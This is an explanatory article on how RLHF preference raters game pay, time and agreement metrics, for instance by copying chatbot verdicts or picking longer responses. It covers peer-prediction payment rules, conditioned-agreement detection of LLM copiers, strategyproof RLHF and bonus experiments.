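# How the people who rate and label data for AI training game their pay and quality metrics

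## How human ratings train a model, and how raters are paid and checked

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of human writing. The first stage of training, called pre-training, makes a model fluent but not helpful or safe, because the writing it imitates contains plenty of errors and abuse. Developers therefore add later stages in which people pick the better of two answers, grade answers on a scale, or write good answers themselves. These people are raters, also called annotators, labellers, crowdworkers or AI trainers. They usually work for a data supplier, a company that recruits, pays and checks them on the developer's behalf.

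Because judgement is hard to observe, suppliers pay and retain people based on things that are easier to count, such as tasks finished, time spent, and agreement with known answers or other raters. Raters game these measures when they score well without exercising the judgement the measures are meant to track. A rater might paste in a chatbot's verdict, or pick the longer response without reading either. How much this matters depends on how a single rating is used to train a model.

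### From one choice to a trained model

The standard method for training a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides its simplest form into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, a second model learns from the result to score any output. Fourth, the developer trains the language model further to produce outputs that score well.

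A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose as better. For example, suppose a user asks a language model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A is short and correct. Response B is twice as long and nicely laid out, but it recommends hot water, which will shrink the jumper. A rater reads both and clicks A, and that click is the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write the label as $(x, y_1, y_2, Z)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $Z$ is 1 or 0 according to the choice. This record doesn't include the reason for the choice or whether the rater read to the end.

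The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. Raters never supplied such numbers, only choices, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning; a lead of 1 point gives A about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding ten points to every score would not change it.

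Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices more probable under this formula. Less probable choices cause larger adjustments, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction changes the scores considerably, while one that confirms it barely changes them. Over many labels, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also explains, the scores settle where the predicted win rates match the recorded ones. If raters prefer one kind of response to another in three out of four comparisons, the gap between their scores settles at about 1.1.

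The procedure fits the reward model to the recorded choices, whatever produced them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model approximates human preferences, not a true reward, which nobody observes, and that pooling comparisons from many different people does not recover a neutral "human preference" either. The basic method also does not account for effort, so a label from someone who knows about wool counts as much as one from someone who judged by the layout.

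In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) makes high-scoring responses more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual objective, which adds a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. Because the reward model replaces the raters in scoring responses that none of them has seen, a habit in their labels can spread well beyond the pairs they judged. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the preference pairs themselves and so depends just as much on the raters.

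### What raters are hired to do now

Comparing and grading chatbot replies is still a large business. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, using leaked documents, that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to work on real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of generated responses. The documents show them steering ChatGPT away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

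Some of the work has shifted from choosing between responses towards writing them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese version of a feature in The Verge, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya into a project run by Mercor, one of the largest suppliers. Several hundred people there were inventing prompts, writing an ideal response to each (a demonstration, which a model can learn to imitate), and listing in detail the criteria that made it ideal (a rubric). One task took hours. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes developers using rubrics both to teach models and to evaluate them, much as a bar exam tests lawyers. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor, which took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, also has contractors grade a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a financial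 memo or a legal brief against detailed rubrics.

Other workers create the tasks. On a project that the supplier Handshake AI runs for OpenAI, freelancers have developed personas and written tasks that reflect real occupations. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* cites a contractor's estimate that 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers have done this work.

Automatic checks and AI-written labels are cheaper alternatives to human ratings. A program can test whether code compiles and prints what it should, so a model can improve by trial and error without a rater. According to 凤凰网, this is why software engineering pulled ahead of other fields. It attributes the boom in rubrics to the lack of an objective test for work such as financial analysis or advertising copy, which led AI companies to pay professionals billions of dollars to write one. In reinforcement learning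 from AI feedback, a language model ranks the responses instead of a person. Coyne notes that early studies found this worked about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. In the best-known version, Constitutional AI, the model applies a list of principles that people have chosen.

Both arrangements still depend on people. Someone has to write the principles and the rubrics, and developers still pay people to judge tone, tact and professional quality, which a program cannot check by running a test. Human ratings can also help train an automated judge. Internal documents suggest that the supplier GlobalLogic is using its raters' work to train a Google system that could replace them, according to Business Standard's account of WIRED's reporting. These accounts give numbers of workers, not the share of the training signal that comes from them, so they do not show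 how much of a current model's behaviour depends on human labels. They do suggest that some of the remaining human judgements affect training more than a choice between two responses does. A preference label applies to one pair of responses, but a developer can use a rubric to score every attempt a model makes at a task, so a criterion that the rubric's writer copied from a chatbot would affect all of those scores.

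### Who pays, who checks, and by what measures

The chain from developer to rater can be long. Google buys rating work from GlobalLogic and Accenture, and used to buy it from Appen, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and others through at least seven staffing firms. Finished work then passes through reviewers. Digital Today reports that Handshake AI carries out two of the three reviews on its OpenAI project, one of them by an expert in the occupation concerned. Raters may know very little about the developer they are working for. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for.

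Nobody along this chain can pay a rater according to how much their work improves the model. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Preference tasks usually have no true label, because two people may legitimately prefer different responses. The finished model's performance is also a late and noisy measure that combines the work of thousands of raters, so it provides almost no information about any one of them. Suppliers and developers therefore use proxy measures instead.

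| Measure | How it works | What it is meant to stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per task | A fixed sum for each finished task | A judgement delivered |
| Pay per hour | A rate for logged time, sometimes with a limit per task | Time spent reading and thinking |
| Time target | An expected or maximum number of minutes for a type of task | Steady work without idling |
| Gold question | A task with a known answer, mixed in unmarked | Accuracy on the tasks whose answers nobody knows |
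| Agreement score | How often a rater's labels match those of other raters or a reviewer | Convergence on a common standard |
| Reviewer's grade | A second person marks the finished work | Quality, as seen by someone who has also done the reading |
| Removal from a project | The supplier suspends or drops a rater whose results or conduct fall short | Protection of the data from unreliable raters |

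Pay varies widely. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and found median pay of $15 an hour. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so their respondents may be more aggrieved than the average rater, but the median is close to the $17–20 an hour that a journalist told Nieman Lab she was paid for most of her projects at Outlier, Scale AI's platform. At the high end, Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that some suppliers pay bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour.

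Time limits narrow the difference between hourly pay and pay per task. A rater at Telus, another of Google's suppliers, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that if he spent ten minutes on a video with a five-minute allowance, he received five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, a rate that other Telus workers reported, he would earn about $1.17 for that task, or $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, a task expired at its maximum time and the rater got nothing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a case at the expensive end of the market in which a client cut the time allowed for each task and pay stopped for work that overran.

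In the survey, 69% of workers had to meet average estimated times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. According to the report in Casilli, one of Google's raters had her timer cut from 30 minutes to 15 for a task that involved reading, fact-checking and rating roughly 500 words per response. A time target is a reasonable guard against idling only if the supplier has correctly estimated how long honest work takes. If the estimate is too low, a rater who meets it has probably read less than the task requires, and the target starts to favor raters who do that.

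Coyne explains that gold questions and agreement scores both rest on assumptions. Testing raters against answers that the developer wrote treats the developer's judgement as the standard and the raters as an extension of it. If raters are tested against each other, the assumption is that careful people would converge on one standard. Neither method suits a project meant to find out how opinion varies. Developers have differed in how they use agreement. OpenAI's researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when they selected raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model described in 2022. Anthropic's researchers, in work published the same year, did not filter on agreement and banned only a few people who were producing very poor data.

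Raters often cannot tell which of these measures is in use. Only 14% of the survey's respondents said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy target based on guidance documents that did not cover many of the responses she had to rate. A reviewer without business expertise marked down work by a former Outlier worker who had it, and managers advised the worker to raise the average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. About 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension.

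### What counts as gaming

Gaming is only one of several possible causes of a bad label. In the wool jumper example, a rater who reads both responses and picks B because he doesn't know that hot water shrinks wool has made an honest error. Suppliers' policies can cause such errors. Google's raters were once told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, as Android Authority recounts, but in late 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they understood.

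Raters can also disagree honestly, which is not a fault. If both responses had been correct, one brisk and one friendly, two careful raters could have chosen differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such disagreement as normal in preference data, which people produce under instructions and time pressure, and with their own cultural assumptions.

Sabotage means giving a wrong answer on purpose. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a contractor who has trained models for several firms told the technology outlet 404 Media that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst output. The same contractor admitted to choosing at random without looking, which is neglect and becomes gaming only if the labels still pass the checks.

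A rater is gaming only if they withhold their judgement and still do well on the measure. For example, a rater might pick response B at a glance because it is longer, finish in a quarter of the allotted time and keep a good quality score. This is still gaming when the longer response happens to be better. In that case the label is correct and matches the one a careful reader would have given, which is why gaming is much harder to find in a dataset than error.

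Some cases are borderline. In an essay reposted on askhoma.pages.dev as *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer who took up AI training recalls having to score replies from 1 to 5 and justify each score, and says management strongly encouraged copying the scoring guide's wording. The writer was following instructions, but justifications copied from the guide look much the same whether or not the rater has read the reply.

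The checks also influence which evasions survive. Liu and colleagues model raters as either careful or guessing at random, and random guessing is the one strategy that gold questions catch easily. Suppose a supplier drops anyone who gets fewer than eight out of ten two-way gold questions right. A rater who guesses at random has about a 5% chance of staying on. A rater who always picks the longer response has about a 68% chance, if the longer one is right four times in five. Raters who evade the checks therefore do better with a signal that takes little effort to use, such as length. Other raters can use the same signal, so the resulting errors are likely to be shared, unlike random noise, which is unrelated to anything in the responses.

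Three forms of gaming matter most. Language model use means submitting a model's verdict or prose as one's own. It saves time and the result can read well to a reviewer, but Mercor's contracts forbid it. A shortcut rule replaces reading with a quick test, such as length or confident tone. Agreement-seeking means reporting what one expects other raters or the reviewer to say. Even a careful rater may read both responses, conclude that A is better, and enter B because they expect everyone else to choose it.

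## Why agreement scores reward guessing what others will say

Suppose a supplier pays a rater a bonus each time her label matches that of another rater, picked at random from those who compared the same two responses, A and B. She reads both and prefers B, but expects 70% of the others to choose A. By her estimate, reporting A gives her a 70% chance of the bonus, compared with 30% for reporting B. The bonus therefore gives her a reason to hide her real preference, even though she has done all the reading the supplier wanted.

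If everyone reasons as she does, raters whose real views split 70/30 will all choose A, and the dataset won't show that three in ten disagreed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70/30 split would produce a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores. When the choices are unanimous, training keeps widening the gap, because no finite gap predicts a win rate of 100%. The widening ends only when the developer stops training or a penalty on large scores halts it, and by then the scores show a mild preference as an overwhelming one.

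The supplier's own figures would meanwhile improve. Careful raters who judge independently and split 70/30 agree with each other 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while raters who all choose the longer response always agree. A supplier comparing two teams on agreement alone would keep the team that chose by length without reading. Comparing raters with a reviewer instead of a random peer doesn't help much, since they can try to predict the reviewer's answer.

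### Paying for forecasts instead of matches

Economists have studied this problem since before language models existed, mostly for product reviews. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) begins with an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be happy, so if the site rewards her for agreeing with other buyers, she won't report what happened.

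In their worked example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of its users and a bad one pleases 45%, so the overall chance that a user is pleased is 65%. A displeased user should suspect that the product is bad, but she should still put the chance that the next user is pleased at about 54%. If she is paid to match the next user's rating, she does slightly better by lying and saying she was pleased.

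Their remedy, the peer-prediction method, treats each report as evidence about what another rater will report. A central operator turns the report "pleased" into a forecast that the other rater has a 71% chance of being pleased, and "displeased" into a forecast of 54%. The operator then pays the rater according to how well the forecast did. One suitable formula is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. For the displeased user, the expected scores are:

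$$\text{honest: } 0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

$$\text{reporting "pleased": } 0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

The scores are negative, but the operator can add a constant to every payment. An honest report gives her the best expected score because it enters her actual belief, 54%, into the formula. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic herself, as long as she trusts the operator to do it properly.

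The method has two serious weaknesses. The operator has to know the 85%, the 45% and the 50% in advance, and honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each rater's best choice if the others are honest too. If every rater always says "pleased", each scores about −0.34, well above the −0.63 that honest raters average in this example, and nobody gains by being the only one to answer differently. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier proof that, with two raters, one two-way question and payments based only on their answers, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays better. Experimental results differ on how often people find such equilibria in practice.

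Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets the forecasts from the raters themselves. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In the opening example, if raters predict on average that 20% will choose B, and 30% do, B scores well. This addresses the case of the rater who knows she is in the minority. Shnayder and colleagues object that forms asking for such predictions are cumbersome and that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities.

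### Subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway

Unlike an eBay buyer, who has an opinion whether or not anyone pays for it, a paid rater forms one only by doing the task. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, added this difference to the theory by letting each rater decide how much effort to put in. For example, workers checking images for adult content can agree perfectly if they all mark every image clean without looking, which Dasgupta and Ghosh call blind agreement. They also point out that Prelec's method needs a very large number of raters on each question, which is too expensive when every label costs money.

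Their own solution uses the fact that raters answer many questions. On a single question, nobody can distinguish agreement that comes from looking from agreement that comes from habit. Across many questions the two look different. Workers who always say "clean" agree just as often when one is judging image 12 and the other image 47. Workers who look at the images agree more often about the same image than about different ones. So the rule pays for matches on the same question and subtracts matches on different questions:

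$$\text{score} = P(\text{match on the same question}) - P(\text{match on different questions})$$

Raters must not know which questions will count for the reward and which for the penalty. Under these conditions, Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for all raters to put in full effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. If there is even a small chance that some trusted rater will report honestly on each task, this is essentially the only equilibrium.

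The proof covers questions with two answers. Many preference tasks instead use a scale, such as "A clearly better", "A slightly better" and "tie", and there graders can raise their scores by merging neighboring grades. If one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, another is likely to give it 1 or 2. Both score higher if they agree to write 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2, because the extra matches on the same essay add more to their scores than the extra penalties subtract. In 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other, Shnayder and colleagues found that the property that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

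Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues propose, closes the loophole by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of answers $i$ and $j$, the designer computes

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i \text{ and } j \text{ on the same question}) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

and counts the pair as agreeing whenever the result is positive. A 1 and a 2 can then count as agreement, so merging them gains nothing. Honest reporting pays at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than any strategy in which a rater answers without looking. The designer can estimate $\Delta$ from the raters' own reports if there are enough questions. With only two answers and the usual positive correlation, the rule reduces to the one from Dasgupta and Ghosh. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) places both rules in one family with plain agreement, since each averages many small scores that depend on whether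 two answers agree.

To apply the rule to preference labels, suppose that A is the response shown first and B the one shown second, that the majority chooses A and B equally often, and that the longer response comes first half the time.

| How both raters answer | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully, with views split 70/30 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
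| Always pick the first response | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always pick the longer response | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule works as its designers intended with raters who always pick the first response, but raters who pick the longer one earn six times as much as careful raters. The model by Dasgupta and Ghosh assumes that a rater who makes no effort can do no better than guess at random. That assumption fails when raters can judge by length, which takes no effort to see and differs from one pair to the next. A chatbot's verdict also takes little effort to get. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing a 2016 working paper by Gao and others that suggested checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had judged spot checks and gold questions very wasteful at the scale needed to create the right incentives.

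A rater can raise her score by picking longer responses without coordinating with anyone. Suppose one rater always picks the longer response while everyone else reads carefully, and the majority chooses the longer response in four pairs out of five. She matches a careful peer 62% of the time, so she scores 0.12 and they score 0.08. Her method scores higher than careful reading whenever the majority chooses the longer response in more than 70% of pairs.

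The rule doesn't help the rater in the opening example either. If she honestly reports B, she scores 0.30 − 0.50, or −0.20, and if she reports A, she scores +0.20. The theory assumes that she knows nothing about the question except her own opinion, so preferring B would make her expect others to choose B more often than usual. But she also knows something about other people's tastes on this pair, and she scores higher by using it.

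### Comparing only where the cheap signal is the same

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a repair for cheap signals that the requester (whoever commissions the labels) can reproduce. If raters might be pasting in a chatbot's verdicts, the requester can ask a chatbot the same questions. For two-way questions, the procedure runs as follows:

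1. The requester collects a language model's answers to all or some of the questions.
2. It sorts the questions into groups, so that the model chose A on every question in one group and B on every question in the other.
3. For each question a rater answered, it picks a random peer who answered the same question and adds a point if the two match.
4. It then takes the peer's answer to another question from the same group, and subtracts a point if that matches the rater's answer to the original question.
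5. It averages the results within each group and combines the groups in proportion to their size.

On a scale with two answers, the only change from correlated agreement is that the penalty comes from questions on which the low-effort signal gave the same answer. On a scale with more than two, the requester also determines which pairs of answers count as a match separately for each such group of questions.

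The effect is easy to see with length, which the requester can measure exactly. If the method scores only the pairs in which the first response, A, is longer, raters who follow length choose A every time. They match as often on different questions as on the same question, so their score drops from 0.50 to 0. The lone length-follower among careful raters also drops to 0. Careful raters keep their 0.08 if length has nothing to do with which response is better. If the majority chooses the longer response four times in five, they fall to about 0.05, because the method no longer credits the part of their agreement that length predicts.

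The effect of a language model is harder to cancel out than the effect of length, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. The proof that honesty scores higher than any kind of cheating assumes that, once the requester accounts for its own sample of the model's answers, a copier's answers add almost no information about the truth or about another copier's answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on two collections of human labels. One had 3,459 social media comments, each judged by five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for whether it was hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons between two model responses, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. They also had each of five models label the data three times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions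 of Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

Both assumptions failed. Labels copied from the same model remained related to each other and to the human labels even after conditioning on a third sample from that model. Conditioning on a different model often left much more of the relationship. A weaker condition held almost everywhere when the requester used the same model as the copier. It requires only that two honest raters have more in common, beyond what the requester's sample predicts, than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest rater do.

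The single exception was GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, the case closest to RLHF. On a measure where 0 means no relationship, two GPT-4 copiers scored 0.26 after conditioning, while two human raters scored 0.23. A copier paired with an honest rater still scored lower than two honest raters, so the exception matters most when there are enough copiers to be paired with each other. A payment rule that works when a tenth of the raters paste in GPT-4's answers could start to reward copying once most of them do it.

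The weaker condition also covers only simple cheating, in which a rater works honestly on some questions and copies or guesses on the rest. Raters who do the reading and then blend their judgement with the model's can score higher than honest raters. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where each of two raters answers "no" only if their own judgement and the model's are both "no". In the most extreme version of this case, blending doubles the score that honest raters would get. They consider such strategies impractical, and say that catching them may require a lot of checking against known answers.

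To test whether the scores could detect cheaters, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real raters with simulated ones. Some copied a language model on every question, some answered at random in proportion to how common each answer was, and some gave the most common label on 90% of questions and guessed on the rest. Each group made up between 0 and 20% of the crowd. The table gives results on the preference comparisons as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original rater outscores a randomly chosen cheater. Random scores would give 0.50. The figures in brackets mark the bottom tenth of trials.

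| Model the cheaters copied | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Expectation–maximisation | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 (0.67) | 0.86 (0.69) | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Mistral | 0.86 (0.66) | 0.89 (0.75) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.93 (0.88) |
| Gemma | 0.80 (0.58) | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.92 (0.86) |
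| Phi | 0.85 (0.68) | 0.82 (0.63) | 0.97 (0.94) | 0.93 (0.88) |

Expectation–maximisation, a standard method from 1979, estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates together, alternating between the two until both stop changing. It matches or slightly beats the new method when cheaters copy any of the four weaker models, but does badly when they copy GPT-4. This is probably because the weaker models' labels differ noticeably from most raters' labels, while GPT-4's resemble a good human rater's. Before conditioning, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to an expert's than two experts' labels were to each other. In the worst tenth of trials with GPT-4 copiers, the three older methods scored below 0.50, which means they ranked cheaters above the original raters more often than not.

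All five models are old by 2026 standards. If the pattern holds, copying from a newer model would be even harder to detect with the older methods. Newer models could also cause problems for the new method, which Zhang and colleagues designed for tasks where human judgement is the standard. They warn that if models became much better than people, the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement.

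The results are hard to apply to a live platform for two reasons. The cheaters were simulated, so nobody has shown that real raters change their behaviour when a supplier pays them this way. The test also treats every original rater as honest, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that some were not, perhaps because some scored below the average cheater. But some of these low scorers may have drawn hard questions, and a supplier that dropped raters on this score alone would drop some of them too.

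The method can be made cheaper by running the model on only some of the questions. Half was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in most of the combinations tested, and sometimes a fifth was enough.

In practice the requester won't know which model a rater uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater several times, conditioning on a different candidate model each time, and keeping the lowest score. An honest rater should do reasonably well every time, whereas a copier should do badly when the score is conditioned on the model they copied. This remained the most reliable method in a test where cheaters chose between two models at random and the requester had samples from both. The test did not cover cheaters who used a model missing from the requester's list. A missing model would matter less if each copier used a different one, because older methods would pick them out as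 unusual. Copiers are harder to catch when many of them use the same model, or the same way of prompting it, and the requester doesn't know about it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rough version of the idea on written reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. They had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 numbers recording praise or criticism on points such as novelty and clarity. They then removed whatever the review shared with a machine-written review of the same paper and compared what was left with other people's reviews. This separated human reviews from machine-written ones better than a direct comparison did, though the method has no proof behind it. A supplier could try something similar on rubrics or written justifications.

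None of this affects the careful rater who enters A because she expects others to. If she reads every pair and always guesses the majority's choice correctly, she scores 0.20 under correlated agreement among honest peers, while they score 0.08. Conditioning on length changes neither score when length is unrelated to the majority's choice. She bases her forecast on reading and thinking about other people's tastes, so the requester can't subtract it by running a chatbot or counting words.

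### Raters who want to change the model

These payment rules all assume that raters care only about their pay. Shnayder and colleagues say so, and give the example of someone with another motive, who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more business. A rater might likewise want the finished model to share her politics or her taste in prose. She is trying to influence the model and may not care how she scores, so she isn't gaming in the sense used here.

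Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse a rater's incentives in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, the developer uses each rater's labels to estimate how much that rater values various features of a response, then looks for the policy with the highest average value across raters. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others do.

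In one small example, two raters judge responses on two features, which could be brevity and warmth. The first rater values only brevity and the second only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, the developer chooses A because its total value is 1.0 against 0.75 for B, and the first rater gets 0.5. If she instead labels as though she disliked warmth, with a weight of −1, her reported value for A falls to 0. The reported total for A drops to 0.5, so B wins with 0.75. The first rater then gets 0.75, and the second gets 0.

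A single rater can do much more harm than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater wants something that a particular response contains only a trace of. To get that response chosen, she claims to care intensely about another of its features, one that matters to nobody. The developer switches to that response, and the group loses almost all the value it would have had. This is a worst case, in which the other raters' preferences are each so weak that one exaggerated claim outweighs all of them together, and the developer believes her claim.

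Completely preventing such behaviour can also make a model much less valuable to raters on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with $k$ raters can, in the worst case, achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average value, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. According to this theorem, if three or more options can win, the only deterministic voting rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always follows the same voter, and a model trained to please only one rater may have no value to the others.

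They therefore settle for approximate protection, with a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) and puts a margin of error around each estimate. For each feature, it takes the median weight across raters instead of the average. It then chooses the policy that does best when every weight takes its least favourable value within the margins. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the third claims 60 instead, the average rises to about 20 but the median stays at 0.5.

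Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

$$\text{gain from misreporting} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{loss in average value} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons each rater labels, and $k$ the number of raters. The two $\kappa$ terms are larger when the comparisons don't test the relevant features well. Having each rater label more comparisons reduces both the temptation to misreport and the loss. Adding raters reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second part steady, so the developer pays for eight times as many labels in total.

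The guarantees also depend on assumptions that may not hold for real responses. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and the policy must be able to adjust every feature independently, but a language model can't easily add detail without adding length. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, so how much the method would protect an actual language model is unknown.

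The claim that the loss disappears as raters and comparisons are added has another problem. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight in a large group, which is safe only if opinions are spread evenly on either side of the average. Suppose one rater in ten gives a feature a weight of 1 and the other nine give it 0. The average weight is 0.1, but the median is 0 however many raters the developer recruits, so the method ignores a feature that a tenth of them care about.

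## Experiments on pay, bonuses and time pressure

Since 2009, researchers have tested how people respond to payment rules, mostly on crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, with tasks that take minutes, pay very little and have right answers. Preference rating, by contrast, usually has no answer key and is some raters' main source of income. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to different pay rates or time limits while they compared language model responses. The closest evidence comes from a small trial of check questions and from recent studies in which raters saw an AI's suggestion before they answered.

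### Paying more, and paying for accuracy

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to put sets of traffic camera images in chronological order. They paid each group a different fixed amount per set, from nothing to ten cents, whether or not the order was right. Workers on the higher rates sorted more sets, but no more accurately. When asked what the work was worth, they also named a higher figure, so they may not have felt better paid than the others.

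Raising a fixed price per task makes doing more tasks more attractive, but a worker who rushes still earns as much per task as one who takes care. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) instead offered bonuses for work that met a quality standard. The bonuses improved some kinds of work, including proofreading, but made no difference to others. They argue that a bonus helps only when a task is effort-responsive, meaning that trying harder improves the result. The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to notice, while the exact standard mattered much less.

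These results are compatible because Mason and Watts raised pay without checking the work first, while Ho and colleagues paid extra for work that passed a check. Ho and colleagues add that Mechanical Turk workers already treat their ordinary pay as conditional, since a requester can reject poor work. A bonus therefore has less effect than it would on top of a guaranteed wage.

The pay scheme also affects how fast people work. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared volunteers with workers paid under several schemes to search telescope data for signs of planets. They found that a requester can use the pay scheme to trade quality for speed. A data supplier makes a similar choice when it decides whether to pay raters by the task or by the hour.

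Extra effort improves preference ratings only some of the time. In the wool jumper example, a rater who tries harder may look up whether hot water shrinks wool and change her label. If two correct responses differ only in tone, she may prefer the same one after ten seconds as after ten minutes. A bonus should therefore help raters most with catching factual errors, but the supplier still needs a trustworthy answer to check their labels against.

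In the largest recent trial of a bonus, workers who were offered one did no better than the rest. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people on Prolific check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Everyone was paid £1.95 to check ten figures, and half were also offered another £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10% of workers.

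The sample was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy elsewhere in the trial, so the bonus probably had very little effect. But the incentive was weak. A worker who thought she had an average chance of winning would have valued the offer at about 7.5p, or 4% of her basic pay. Beck and colleagues also suggest that some of the work was simply too hard. Workers caught 82% of the errors involving a misspelt or invented number, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. A bonus doesn't teach workers those rules, so a supplier that offers one to raters without the relevant expertise could have the same problem.

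Chatbots make newer bonus trials harder to interpret. *Artificial Effort* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models received the instructions for a human participant, including a promise of $0.50 for each correct answer. The promise did not significantly change their scores. If a third of the people in a bonus trial paste in a chatbot's answers regardless of the bonus, the average effect of the bonus will be about a third smaller than its effect on the people who do the work themselves. A bonus could also lead more people to use a chatbot, which would raise accuracy without any increase in human effort.

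### Paying raters by each other's answers

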